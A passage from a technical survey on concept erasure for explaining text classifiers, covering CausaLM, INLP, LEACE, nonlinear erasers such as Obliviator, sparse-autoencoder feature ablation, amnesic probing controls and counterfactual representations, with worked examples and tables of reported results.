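Here *p_l* and *p′_l* are the probabilities that the original and new classifiers assign to class *l*. The name stands for textual representation-based average treatment effect. The formula takes absolute values before averaging, so accidental differences between the two classifiers add to the estimate instead of cancelling out.

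### True and estimated effects

To check the estimates, Feder and colleagues built a dataset of texts with known counterfactuals, the Enriched Equity Evaluation Corpus (EEEC). It has 33,738 synthetic sentences generated from 42 templates. Each sentence describes a person's mood, which the classifier has to predict. For "Sara feels excited as she walks to the gym", the gender counterfactual replaces Sara with Dan and changes the pronoun to match, while the race counterfactual replaces Sara with Nia. The true effect is the average absolute change in the original classifier's probabilities when each text is replaced with its counterfactual.

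A second test measured the effect of adjectives on sentiment classification of film and product reviews. The counterfactual was the same review with every adjective deleted, so "It's a lovely table" became "It's a table". The treated-concept head predicted whether a hidden word was an adjective, and the control head labelled the other words' parts of speech.

Each test had three versions. In the balanced version, the concept had almost no correlation with the label. In the other two, the researchers selected texts or names to create a correlation, which was weaker in the gentle version (0.07 for gender and 0.40 for adjectives) and stronger in the aggressive version (0.25 for gender and 0.76 for adjectives).

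| Concept | Version | True effect | CausaLM | INLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | Balanced | 0.397 | 0.385 | not tested |
| Adjectives | Gentle | 0.376 | 0.351 | not tested |
| Adjectives | Aggressive | 0.634 | 0.603 | not tested |
| Gender | Balanced | 0.086 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| Gender | Gentle | 0.113 | 0.135 | 0.331 |
| Gender | Aggressive | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.437 |
| Race | Balanced | 0.014 | 0.046 | 0.591 |
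| Race | Gentle | 0.027 | 0.040 | 0.621 |
| Race | Aggressive | 0.345 | 0.332 | 0.650 |

CausaLM's estimates are all within 0.04 of the true effects, and they show the large jump in the effect of race in the aggressive version. Its estimates of small effects are less reliable. In the balanced version, its estimate for race is more than three times the true value, and from the balanced to the gentle version, the estimate falls slightly even though the true effect doubles.

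Feder and colleagues suggest that INLP overestimates because it does nothing to preserve control concepts. That can't be the whole explanation, since the INLP comparison also used a different classification algorithm, and any differences between its predictions and BERT's would count as part of the effect. Subtracting the average prediction for texts without the concept from the average for texts with it also did badly, giving 0.01 for adjectives in the balanced version. This is partly because adjectives raise some predictions and lower others, and these changes cancel when the averaging comes before the absolute value.

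The gender and race results also call for caution. For gender, CausaLM estimates the effect of removing the concept, but the true effect in the table comes from swapping a man for a woman. If the new classifier ignores gender, it gives both versions of a sentence the same output. The two removal effects for that pair must then add up to at least the swap effect, so their average can be as low as half of it. A perfect removal could therefore give an estimate well below the true effect, which makes close agreement between the two weaker evidence than it looks. The adjectives test doesn't have this problem, because its counterfactual is also a removal.

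Feder and colleagues had no counterfactuals for review topics, so they judged those estimates by their plausibility. In the balanced version, a topic typical of film reviews had an estimated effect of 0.207 on film reviews and 0.140 on electronics reviews. Adding a second control topic lowered the estimate for film reviews to 0.190, so some of the original estimate may have come from a related topic, though the change is small.

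### What replacing the model costs

CausaLM compares two classifiers with different encoders and different heads. It therefore estimates how predictions would differ if the classifier had been built without the concept, which can differ from how much the existing classifier relies on it. Suppose a classifier lowers its rating because a review contains "rude waiter", and most such reviews also end with "we won't be back". A new classifier without service information can learn to give the same low ratings based on the closing sentence. CausaLM would then report almost no effect, even though the original classifier would give a higher rating if the review described a friendly waiter instead.

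Training also varies from run to run and changes the encoder in ways unrelated to the concept. Feder and colleagues therefore compute the same difference with a BERT that had extra training on the test domain but no forgetting task. This comparison is worth making because it shows how large a difference retraining produces by itself. The method also requires the classifier's training data and a separately retrained encoder for each concept.

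The forgetting task also does not guarantee that the concept is gone. The service head may fail because the encoder adapted faster than it did during training, even though a newly trained probe would still detect the concept. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) describe this kind of adversarial removal as often incomplete and hard to train in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*.

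### Why nonlinear erasure is harder

A linear eraser such as LEACE only has to make the average vector the same for every concept value, but preventing every possible probe from recovering the concept requires making the whole distribution of vectors the same.

Suppose the vectors for praise lie on a circle of radius 1 and those for complaints lie on a circle of radius 2, both centred on the origin. The averages are equal, so LEACE changes nothing, yet a probe that computes a vector's length separates the groups perfectly. No linear projection removes the difference except one that deletes everything, because the complaints are spread twice as widely as the praise along any direction. A nonlinear map that scales every vector to length 1 removes the radius and keeps the angle.

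In a real network, nobody knows in advance what shape separates the groups, and a probe could use infinitely many functions. A sufficiently complicated function will separate the groups in any finite sample, even when the concept and the representation are unrelated. Practical methods therefore limit the search to reasonably smooth functions.

Kernel methods apply a linear eraser to a large fixed set of nonlinear features of each vector, such as squares and products of its entries. A kernel is a similarity function that lets a computer do this without listing the features. R-LACE and SAL both have kernel versions. Akbari and colleagues point out that these methods protect only against probes that are linear in the chosen features. If the features include squared length, the eraser can equalise the groups' average squared length, but a probe that uses the fourth power of length may still tell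 the groups apart.

Rate-distortion methods such as FaRM and KRaM measure how many bits are needed to store a set of vectors at a given precision. Vectors that are spread out need more bits. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) explains that these methods spread out the vectors that share a concept value, so that they no longer form a recognisable cluster. The paper's own method instead learns a projection that makes the distributions of vectors with different concept values match. The paper also warns that a nonlinear eraser can damage information unrelated to the concept.

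### Removing decomposed components

In *TaCo*, Jourdan, Béthune and colleagues (2023) break the representation into components and delete those that matter most for the protected concept. They tested this on biographies, with gender as the concept and predicting profession as the task. The method stacks the last-layer vectors of all texts into a matrix *A* and approximates it as a product *UW* with 20 components, using a standard decomposition such as principal component analysis. Each column of *U* gives the strength of one component in each text.

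To rank the components, TaCo multiplies their strengths by random numbers between 0 and 1 and records how the outputs of a gender classifier and a profession classifier vary. A component's total Sobol index is the share of that variation due to it, alone or in combination with others. The gender classifier is a small neural network, so the ranking can detect nonlinear uses of a component. TaCo deletes the components with the highest ratio of gender importance to profession importance, then trains a new profession classifier on the remaining components.

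In RoBERTa, a 2019 relative of BERT, one component with an importance of 32% for gender and 5% for profession responded to words like "she" and "his". Another, with an importance of 16% for gender and 12% for profession, reflected professions with an unequal gender balance, such as dietitian and software engineer, so deleting it removes information about both gender and profession.

On four language models, TaCo lowered the gender accuracy of a two-layer neural network more than INLP, R-LACE or LEACE did, with a similar loss of profession accuracy. Jourdan and colleagues argue that no model can recover the deleted information. That is true of the deleted components, but the components TaCo keeps can still contain information about gender. For example, one component that TaCo would keep for its 33% importance for profession also had 12% importance for gender. When TaCo uses principal components,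 it maps old vectors to new ones linearly and uses a nonlinear classifier only to choose the components. Much of the drop in gender accuracy may come from cutting RoBERTa's 768 dimensions to fewer than 20.

### The leading nonlinear erasers

Obliviator, the method of Akbari and colleagues, measures dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). For *n* texts its estimate is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}} = \frac{1}{n^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(KHLH)$$

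The matrix *K* records how similar the representations of each pair of texts are, *L* records how similar their concept values are, and *H* subtracts averages. The value is high when texts with similar representations tend to share a concept value. With suitable kernels, the value over the whole population is zero only if the representation and the concept are independent.

Obliviator trains a small network that maps the vectors to new ones that have a low HSIC with the concept. The training also rewards a high HSIC with the original vectors and, if labels are available, with the main task. A second step selects functions of the new vectors that are uncorrelated with the concept but strongly correlated with the information to be kept. These become the input to another small network, and the cycle repeats. Akbari and colleagues remove the concept gradually because a single optimisation with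 such conflicting goals would probably end in a poor compromise.

The researchers tested each eraser with several nonlinear probes and used the result from the most accurate one. On BERT representations without task labels, the best earlier method left the probe 8 points above chance for gender in biographies, and 9 and 12 points above for race in two sets of tweets. When the researchers first trained BERT on the main task and gave the erasers the task labels, the best earlier method left the probe 12 to 14 points above chance. Obliviator reduced the probe's accuracy to roughly chance in all of these tests.

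Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, instead preserve information through reconstruction. An encoder turns a representation *X* into an erased vector *Z*, and a decoder learns to rebuild *X* from *Z* and the concept label *C*. The training loss is the reconstruction error plus a multiple of the HSIC between *Z* and *C*. Because the decoder receives *C* separately, *Z* needs to hold only the other information in *X*.

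If reconstruction and independence are both perfect, *Z* keeps as much as any erased representation can. The argument uses mutual information *I*, the amount that one variable reveals about another, and entropy *H*, the uncertainty about a variable. Because *X* determines *C*,

$$I(X;Z) = I(C;Z) + I(X;Z\mid C) = 0 + H(X\mid C) - H(X\mid Z,C) = H(X\mid C)$$

Independence makes the first term zero, and perfect reconstruction makes *H(X | Z, C)* zero. No representation independent of the concept can do better. The theorem describes an ideal that a trained network only approaches, so the evidence that a concept has been erased still comes from probes.

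The table gives the results that Simai and colleagues report for the biographies. Most figures are approximate. The Obliviator column ranges from its weaker to its stronger results. For BERT, only the stronger results used profession labels. The new method used no profession labels.

| Representation | Gender probe accuracy | Profession accuracy, new method | Profession accuracy, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
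| BERT | 56% | 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| LLaMA 3.2 1B | 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

Always guessing the more common gender gave 53.5% accuracy in the R-LACE experiment. By that baseline, the BERT result is close to full erasure, while the LLaMA probe still recovers a fair amount of gender information. Unedited BERT vectors gave a profession accuracy of 79.1% in the same experiment, so hiding gender from a strong probe with the new method lowers profession accuracy by about five points. This figure is rough because the two studies trained their classifiers differently.

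Thorough erasure unavoidably loses some task information when the concept is correlated with the task. Jourdan and colleagues calculate that profession alone predicts gender with at least 62% accuracy in this dataset. A representation that identified every profession perfectly would therefore reveal gender at that rate, and an eraser that pushes the probe's accuracy below 62% has to destroy some information about profession. Akbari and colleagues similarly found that erasure reduced sentiment accuracy more as they strengthened the correlation between race and sentiment in a set of tweets.

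This matters for explanation because food and service are correlated in the same way. Simai and colleagues assume that the information to be kept is independent of the concept, which is false for these reviews. A representation fully independent of service cannot keep all the food information. Stronger erasure therefore makes the confounding problem worse, because a drop in the predicted rating could come from losing either food or service information.

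There is also a practical obstacle, because Obliviator and the new encoder output vectors in a coordinate system that the explained model's head was not trained on. The accuracies above come from classifiers newly trained on those vectors, so, as with CausaLM, they do not measure how much the original classifier relies on the concept. The decoder of Simai and colleagues maps vectors back to the original space, but it needs a concept value as input, so it replaces the concept instead of removing it.

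### Switching off features that nobody labelled

All of these methods need texts labelled for the concept. Other methods use an algorithm to find directions that influence the classifier, and people name them afterwards. HI-Concept (Zhao et al., 2024) learns a set of concept vectors and a small network that rebuilds the classifier's internal vector from the concepts' activations (how strongly each concept is present). During training it switches off random groups of concepts and rewards large changes in the prediction, so it favours concepts with large effects.

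Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, use a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each vector with a few active features out of many. It encodes the internal vector *h* as a list of activations *z*, keeps the ten largest and sets the rest to zero, then rebuilds the vector:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{enc}h + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat h = W_{dec}z + b_{dec}$$

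ClassifSAE adds two terms to the usual training loss of a sparse autoencoder. The first trains a small classifier to reproduce the explained model's predictions from a selected subset of the features, which concentrates the relevant information in that subset. The second penalizes any feature that is active in more than 10% of the texts, which discourages vague features. The final explanation uses about 20 features.

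Switching off feature *j* means setting *z_j* to zero before rebuilding the vector. This subtracts the feature's direction, multiplied by its activation:

$$\hat h_{\setminus j} = \hat h - z_j w_j$$

where *w_j* is column *j* of *W_dec*. The explained model's remaining layers, which are unchanged, then process both *ĥ* and *ĥ*∖*j*. A label flip occurs if the most probable class differs between the two. The total variation distance measures the shift in probabilities as half the sum of the absolute differences. Suppose switching off a "rude staff" feature changes the lobster review's probabilities in the same way as the friendly waiter did, where the absolute differences summed to 0.6. The label flips from four stars to five, and the distance is 0.30.

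Both predictions use a rebuilt vector, so the test is informative only if rebuilding preserves the model's behaviour. Le Bail and colleagues checked how often the prediction stayed the same when *ĥ* replaced *h*. They compared the methods on seven language models and four datasets of news, film reviews and tweets. The table gives averages over the datasets for three of the models. The standard autoencoder has neither addition.

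| Model | Method | Prediction unchanged by rebuilding | Label flips where feature is active | Texts where feature is active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | HI-Concept | 99.3% | 29.7% | 39.2% |
| BERT | Standard autoencoder | 97.4% | 2.0% | 20.4% |
| BERT | ClassifSAE | 97.7% | 9.9% | 9.5% |
| GPT-J 6B | HI-Concept | 99.4% | 26.2% | 59.1% |
| GPT-J 6B | Standard autoencoder | 94.5% | 9.0% | 35.5% |
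| GPT-J 6B | ClassifSAE | 97.1% | 12.0% | 9.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HI-Concept | 98.3% | 7.3% | 61.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Standard autoencoder | 88.9% | 16.0% | 41.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ClassifSAE | 96.4% | 17.6% | 10.1% |

The flip rates count only texts in which the feature is active. Switching off an inactive feature changes nothing, so averaging over all texts would multiply each flip rate by the share of texts in which the feature is active. If a feature is active in 5% of reviews and switching it off flips 40% of their predictions, its flip rate over all reviews is 2%. By that average, it would rank below a feature that is active in every review and flips 3%, even though it matters far more to the reviews in which it is active.

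The choice can reverse a comparison between methods. On Llama, ClassifSAE's features flip more than twice as many labels as HI-Concept's where they are active. Multiplying the average flip rate by the average activity gives roughly 1.8% of all texts for ClassifSAE and 4.5% for HI-Concept. (This is only approximate, because the product of two averages is not the average of the products.)

Le Bail and colleagues liken the two averages to the average treatment effect and the average effect on the treated. The comparison is imperfect for the average over all texts, because a true average treatment effect also includes the effect of adding the feature to texts that lack it, which switching features off does not measure.

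HI-Concept achieves high flip rates on the smaller models, but texts that share one of its features are less similar in meaning, as measured by a separate sentence encoder, than texts that activate the same ClassifSAE feature. People would presumably find the ClassifSAE features easier to name, although the similarity score doesn't test this directly.

Testing features one at a time can also understate the effect of a concept that several of them share. If three features all respond to complaints about staff, switching off one may change little because the other two remain. Le Bail and colleagues examined this on a news classifier by switching off growing groups of features associated with the same class. At first, the standard autoencoder's features lowered accuracy less than ClassifSAE's did, but the difference disappeared once the whole group was off.

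A discovered feature may also combine concepts that a person would separate. If complaints about service and food usually occur together, one feature may respond to both, and its flip rate can't be divided between them.

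## Checking that an erasure removed the concept and little else

If an erasure leaves some of the concept behind, the model being explained may keep using what remains, and the estimated effect will be too small. If it removes other information too, the prediction may change for reasons unrelated to the concept. Researchers have developed controls for both problems, but an erasure can pass them and still lead to a wrong estimate of an effect's size.

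### Amnesic probing and its two controls

Elazar and colleagues tested BERT by erasing a grammatical property with INLP and measuring the loss in word prediction accuracy, a method they called amnesic probing. Almost any edit can do some damage, so a drop in accuracy alone proves little. They therefore added two controls.

One control deletes the same number of randomly chosen directions. If erasing the property hurts task performance more than this control does, the erased directions mattered for the task. Otherwise, the experiment gives no evidence that BERT uses the property.

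In the other control, the researchers restored the property by attaching a 32-number code for its correct value to each erased vector, then retrained the output layer. If accuracy recovers, losing the property is enough to explain the earlier drop; otherwise, the eraser must have removed something else as well.

Accuracy should rise above its original level to count as recovery, because adding the codes to unedited vectors raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points. Retraining the output layer on the erased vectors without the codes would also be a useful comparison, since retraining can repair some damage by itself.

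### Repeating the experiment with more precise erasers

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* repeats the experiment on BERT with three of the original six properties: a word's dependency label (its grammatical role, such as subject or object), fine-grained part of speech and coarse part of speech. The data for the other three was not available.

For a property with many values, mean projection finds one direction per value, from the average of all the other vectors to the average of the vectors with that value. It then removes all these directions at once. INLP removes one direction per value in every round.

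The table shows word prediction accuracy, which was 94.1% before any edit. The "original" rows are the results of Elazar and colleagues.

| Property | Eraser | Directions removed | Accuracy after erasure | After random deletion | After giving the property back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | INLP, original | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% | 73.8% |
| | INLP, repeat | 779 | 8.7% | 4.7% | 87.1% |
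| | Mean projection | 41 | 79.5% | 94.0% | 96.8% |
| | LEACE | 41 | 86.8% | 93.7% | 96.6% |
| Fine part of speech | INLP, original | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% | 92.7% |
| | INLP, repeat | 765 | 14.6% | 4.9% | 92.2% |
| | Mean projection | 45 | 65.4% | 93.9% | 96.8% |
| | LEACE | 45 | 71.0% | 94.0% | 96.8% |
| Coarse part of speech | INLP, original | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% | 97.3% |
| | INLP, repeat | 240 | 73.0% | 90.2% | 96.6% |
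| | Mean projection | 12 | 86.9% | 94.1% | 96.8% |
| | LEACE | 12 | 90.2% | 94.0% | 96.8% |

(INLP's 779 directions exceed BERT's 768 dimensions because directions from different rounds overlap.)

Mean projection and LEACE pass both controls for all three properties. In the repeat, INLP fails the random-deletion control for dependency labels and fine parts of speech, and accuracy for those two properties does not fully recover when the labels are returned. The methods that pass the random-deletion control and those that fail it are the same when BERT has to predict hidden words instead of visible ones.

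The broad conclusion of Elazar and colleagues still holds, since removing any of the three properties does more harm than random deletion, but the sizes of the losses change with more precise erasers. Erasing fine parts of speech caused a loss of 82 points in the original experiment, but 29 with mean projection and 23 with LEACE. For dependency labels, the loss fell from 87 points to 15 and 7, respectively. Erasing dependency labels originally did the most damage, but with the precise erasers, erasing fine parts of speech does. Elazar and colleagues had warned against ranking properties by these losses, because INLP removed a different number of directions for each.

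INLP passed the random-deletion control for fine parts of speech in the original experiment but failed it in the repeat. The researchers who ran the repeat attribute the difference mostly to random variation in INLP's training, which led it to remove 180 more directions. They report results from a single run but say that other runs looked similar.

The coarse part-of-speech rows give the most reason to doubt these controls. INLP does reasonably well on both controls, yet its estimate of the damage in the repeat is 21 points, compared with 7 for mean projection and 4 for LEACE. So the controls can detect a badly damaged representation, but they can't show which of these estimates is correct.

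Random deletion is also a weak control when the eraser removes few directions, because deleting 12 to 45 random directions out of 768 barely affects BERT and changes the vectors less than the erasure does. For dependency labels, the average cosine similarity between original and edited vectors was 0.97 after random deletion and 0.83 after mean projection (1 means no change in direction). A fairer control would match the size of the edit as well as the number of directions.

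### When erasing the answer changes nothing

A classifier may still use a concept even if erasing it leaves the predictions unchanged. In *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023) tested whether unchanged predictions show that a concept is unused, using a task where they knew which properties determine the answer.

The task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ by a single noun phrase. "I saw a poodle" implies "I saw a dog", but "I didn't see a poodle" does not imply "I didn't see a dog". The correct answer depends only on how the two phrases are related and whether the context reverses the direction of inference. A probe could detect both properties in a version of RoBERTa that got 79.8% of the answers right.

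Erasing either property with INLP changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points. Erasing the combination of the two raised it by 0.3 points. Even erasing the correct answer itself cost only 1.6 points, although a new probe's accuracy at predicting that answer fell from 78.1% to 40.6%. (In a second version of RoBERTa, erasing the answer cost 16.5 points.)

Rozanova and colleagues suggest that the network stores this information redundantly and that INLP removed too few of its many dimensions to matter. They also treat the classifier's head as linear. If it is, the head is a linear predictor of the answer, and it was still right about 78% of the time on vectors where the new probe was right 41% of the time, so the probe missed information that was still there. If the head is not linear, it may have used information that linear erasure leaves behind. In either case the removal failed, so the unchanged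 predictions are not evidence that the classifier ignores these properties.

This also weakens the finding that BERT does not need phrase boundaries, because that property has only two values and INLP removed few directions for it.

Rozanova and colleagues propose mnestic probing as an alternative, which keeps only the directions that INLP found. Accuracy rose sharply as they added back the directions for the correct answer or for the combination of the two properties. Adding back the directions for the context property alone raised accuracy little faster than adding random ones. Results with random directions varied widely, and as few as three sometimes restored full accuracy, so this test needs comparisons with many random sets of directions.

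### Completeness and selectivity

In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) score the edit before anyone looks at the explained model's predictions. Completeness measures how fully the edit changed the target concept, and selectivity measures how little it changed other concepts. Both scores come from validation probes, which are separate from the probes that guided the edit. The validation probes are trained on different texts and only on unedited vectors.

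Let *P̂_Z* be the validation probe's probabilities for the values of concept *Z* after the edit, and let *δ* be the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences. An edit that replaces one value with another should make the probe certain of the new value. If *P\*_Z* gives that value probability 1, then

$$c = 1 - \delta(\hat P_Z,\ P^*_Z)$$

An edit that removes a concept with *k* values should leave the probe with no preference, so the target is the uniform distribution *U*. The distance from it is at most 1 − 1/*k*, and the formula rescales it:

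$$c = 1 - \frac{k}{k-1}\,\delta(\hat P_Z,\ U)$$

For any other concept *Z_j*, the probabilities should stay as they were. Selectivity is

$$s = 1 - \frac{1}{m}\,\delta(\hat P_{Z_j},\ P_{Z_j}), \qquad m = \max\big(1-\min P_{Z_j},\ \max P_{Z_j}\big)$$

where *m* is the largest distance possible from the original probabilities. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores, 2*cs*/(*c* + *s*), so an edit that does nothing scores zero despite perfect selectivity.

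Suppose an eraser targets service, and afterwards the validation probe still gives praise of the service a probability of 0.9. That is 0.4 away from an even split, so completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2. If the probability of praise for the food fell from 0.8 to 0.6, selectivity is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75. Reliability is 0.32.

Canby and colleagues tested six methods on BERT with sentences such as "the boy with the keys [blank] the door", where BERT fills the blank with "locks" or "lock". The target concept was whether the subject ("boy") is singular or plural. The other concept was whether the noun just before the blank ("keys") is singular or plural. These are the final-layer results, with each method at its most reliable setting.

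| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear replacement | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Nonlinear replacement | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Nonlinear replacement | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Nonlinear replacement | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Linear removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| R-LACE | Linear removal | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

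AlterRep uses INLP's probes to push a vector towards the other value, and the nonlinear methods change a vector until a small neural network predicts the other value. Stronger settings generally made an edit more complete and less selective. The nonlinear methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9 and AlterRep in layers 10 to 12, while the two removal methods came last in nearly every layer. More reliable edits tended to cause larger drops in BERT's accuracy at choosing the verb.

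These scores are weaker evidence against erasure than they appear. Completeness measures how close the probe's output for each text is to an even split. If a probe returned "singular" with a probability of 0.95 for every erased vector, its output would contain no information about the subject, yet completeness would be 0.1. Canby and colleagues acknowledge that erased vectors may be unlike anything the probes saw in training. No sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural, whereas replacing one value with the other gives a vector that corresponds to a real sentence.

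A low score is still a reason for caution when explaining a model, because the model's head wasn't trained on erased vectors either and may process them as if the concept had a definite value. The experiment covers one task and one model and doesn't include mean projection or LEACE, so it doesn't show how reliable the more precise erasers are.

### Probes that learn the wrong feature

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, argue that the problem starts with the probe. A probe trained to find a concept may also use the task's features if the concept and task are correlated. An erasure method that relies on this probe then mixes or deletes the wrong information. This can happen even when the concept's own features predict it perfectly.

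A probe trained to detect service can also use food, even when service alone is enough to classify every review. Suppose a representation has one entry for food, *f*, and one for service, *s*. Two reviews praise the service, at (*f*, *s*) = (1, 1) and (−1, 3), and two complain about it, at (−1, −1) and (1, −3). A probe that uses only *s* classifies all four correctly, and the closest reviews are at a distance of 1 from its boundary. A probe that gives food and service equal weight is just as accurate, but all four reviews are at a distance of 1.41 from its boundary. INLP often uses a max-margin probe, which places the boundary as far as possible from the closest examples, so training produces the probe that mixes food and service.

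INLP then removes the direction (1, 1), which changes the food entry from *f* to (*f* − *s*)/2. A head that uses only the food entry ignored service before the erasure but responds to it afterwards. For two reviews with equally good food (*f* = 1), the food entry becomes 2 when service is terrible (*s* = −3) and −1 when it is excellent (*s* = 3). A new probe still does better than chance on the edited vectors, so INLP projects again and deletes everything.

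Kumar and colleagues prove this more generally for representations that keep concept and task features in separate entries. The probe will use task features whenever they also separate the concept's values among the texts closest to the ideal boundary. Kumar and colleagues also prove that repeated projections can reduce the whole representation to zero.

To test this in practice, they trained "clean" classifiers on texts that all had the same value of the concept, so the classifiers had no reason to use it. Erasing that concept should then change nothing. They kept the classifier's head frozen and varied how often the concept and task labels agreed in the data given to INLP, from 50% (no correlation) upwards.

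One task was to detect whether one sentence contradicts another, with the presence of negation words as the concept. INLP reduced the classifier for this task to random guessing at every level of correlation except 50%. On two Twitter tasks, with the author's gender and race as the concepts, accuracy fell below 60% wherever there was a correlation. Someone using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that all of these classifiers relied on the erased concept.

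Stopping INLP early isn't a safe solution. In a synthetic task, the concept was sentence length, which the researchers could change directly in the text. When the task and concept labels agreed on 80% of examples, the classifier was more sensitive to length by the time accuracy began to drop than it had been before any erasure. Changing the length at that point moved its output probability by about 25 percentage points.

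Adversarial training, the approach behind CausaLM's forgetting task, had similar problems. It reduced but did not eliminate reliance on negation, and it made a clean classifier start to rely on the concept. Kumar and colleagues measured reliance with a spuriousness score, which compares a classifier's accuracy with that of a clean classifier on texts where the usual correlation fails, such as reviews that praise the food and complain about the service. If the clean classifier is right on 80% of these texts and the other classifier is right on 60%, the score is |1 − 60/80| = 0.25.

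### Balanced data, closed-form erasure and better probes

Balancing the data prevented the collapse on the negation task, but it is not always enough. The four reviews above are already balanced, since praise for the food is equally common among reviews that praise the service and reviews that complain about it. The probe still goes wrong because of which reviews lie near the boundary. In the synthetic task, INLP eventually reduced accuracy to chance even without a correlation.

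Closed-form erasers such as LEACE and mean projection avoid this error because they use group averages instead of a trained probe. The average is (0, 2) for reviews that praise the service and (0, −2) for the others. These differ only in the service entry, so both methods change that entry and leave the food entry as it is.

This protection disappears if the data is unbalanced. Suppose reviews with matching opinions, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), become three times as common as the other two. The averages are now (0.5, 1.5) and (−0.5, −1.5). Mean projection changes the food entry to 0.9*f* − 0.3*s*, and LEACE changes it to 0.75*f* − 0.25*s*. A head that uses only the food entry again responds to service. A user therefore needs both balanced data and a closed-form eraser, because each fixes an error that the other leaves. Balancing requires labels for the confounder, so it can't correct for unlabelled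 confounders.

Better validation probes can reveal a bad edit but can't prevent one. Canby and colleagues trained theirs on a subset of sentences in which the two nouns' grammatical numbers were unrelated, so the probes were less likely to confuse them. But a validation probe is also a trained classifier, so it can still pick up other correlated features that the researchers did not measure.

Canby and colleagues also argue that earlier critics tested only whether someone could retrain a model to use an erased concept, which matters less for explaining an existing model. But Kumar and colleagues used frozen heads in their main INLP experiments, so their criticism applies directly to explanation, although it is much stronger against INLP than against closed-form erasure on balanced data.

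### Checks to run before interpreting a result

Someone who has erased service from a rating classifier and seen the ratings change, or not change, should run at least these checks.

1. Train new linear and nonlinear probes for service on the edited vectors, and test them on new reviews. Do this at later layers too, because a network can rebuild what an eraser removed. When Elazar and colleagues erased coarse part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes at later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) found the same kind of recovery in a small language model. Deleting the direction that marked memorised text reduced the signal at that layer from 0.64 to 0.16, but it partly returned two layers later, and the model kept reciting the text.

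2. Measure how well probes trained on unedited, balanced data can still predict food, ambiance and noise after the edit. A large fall means that the eraser removed more than service.

3. Compare the change in ratings with many random deletions that move the vectors by a similar amount. Then give the service labels back and see whether the original predictions return.

4. Repeat the erasure with a second eraser and different random seeds, and report the range of estimates. Mean projection and LEACE both passed the controls on BERT, but one estimated almost twice the effect of the other for two of the three properties.

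5. Erase something that the classifier certainly uses, such as the rating itself. If the predictions barely change, the method is too weak for an unchanged prediction to mean anything.

6. Train a clean classifier on reviews that all have the same opinion of service, then erase service from it with the same procedure. If its predictions change as much as those of the explained model, the original result is no evidence that the explained model uses service.

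## Replacing one concept value with another in the representation

Even an erasure that passes every check only estimates the effect of removing a concept. An auditor of a hiring classifier usually wants to know something else, such as what it would predict if "female" became "male". In *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations*, Lemberger and Saillenfest (2024) answer this question by editing the text's vector to approximate the one the encoder would have produced if the text had another concept value.

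### Keeping one part and predicting the other

The method splits a representation *x* into two parts at right angles to each other. The part *x*∥ lies in the directions that have covariance with the concept, and the rest, *x*⊥, is linearly guarded. To give the text the concept value *z*, the method keeps *x*⊥ and predicts a new *x*∥ from it:

$$x_{Z\leftarrow z} = \big(W(z)\,x^{\perp} + b(z),\ \ x^{\perp}\big)$$

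For each concept value *z*, a separate least-squares regression on the texts with that value gives the weights *W(z)* and *b(z)*. The method needs concept labels but no counterfactual texts, and the explained model keeps its original head.

In the two-entry example used for the linear erasers, *x*∥ is the first entry and *x*⊥ is the second. Suppose the two entries vary together in the same way among reviews that praise the service and reviews that complain about it. Both regressions then have a slope of 1/2, with intercepts of +1 for praise and −1 for complaints:

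$$(x_1, x_2) \mapsto (x_2/2 \pm 1,\ x_2)$$

The praising review at (2, 1) had a 0.953 probability of a favourable rating. Its counterfactual representation is (−0.5, 1) for a complaint, where the probability is 0.622, and (1.5, 1) for praise, where it is 0.924. LEACE maps the review to (0.5, 1), midway between these two vectors, where the probability is 0.818. Removing the service information therefore lowers the probability by 0.135, while changing praise to a complaint lowers it by 0.330, almost two and a half times as much.

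The difference between removal and replacement also depends on how common each concept value is. If 80% of the reviews praised the service, LEACE's output would be much closer to the praise vector. With a linear head, erasure would then change the average logit of the praising reviews by a fifth as much as replacement would, and that of the complaining reviews by four fifths as much. A user could wrongly conclude that complaints affect the classifier four times as much as praise, when the difference comes only from the proportion of each kind of review.

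Replacement also gives a separate estimate for each change of value. For a concept such as race, it can show which group the classifier treats differently, whereas erasure gives one estimate for the whole concept. Texts that don't mention the service can be assigned a third value with its own regression.

### When this equals Pearl's counterfactual

A counterfactual in Pearl's sense changes the concept while the unobserved influences behind the text, or noise, stay fixed. Nobody observes the noise directly, so his procedure first infers it from what is known about the text. Lemberger and Saillenfest show that their vector is the expected result of this procedure if four assumptions hold:

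1. The concept has no common cause with the rest of the representation, and all its values are equally common.
2. The concept influences *x*∥ but not *x*⊥.
3. Within each concept group, the vectors have a Gaussian distribution, and *x*⊥ has the same mean and covariance in every group.
4. Each concept value has its own independent noise in *x*∥.

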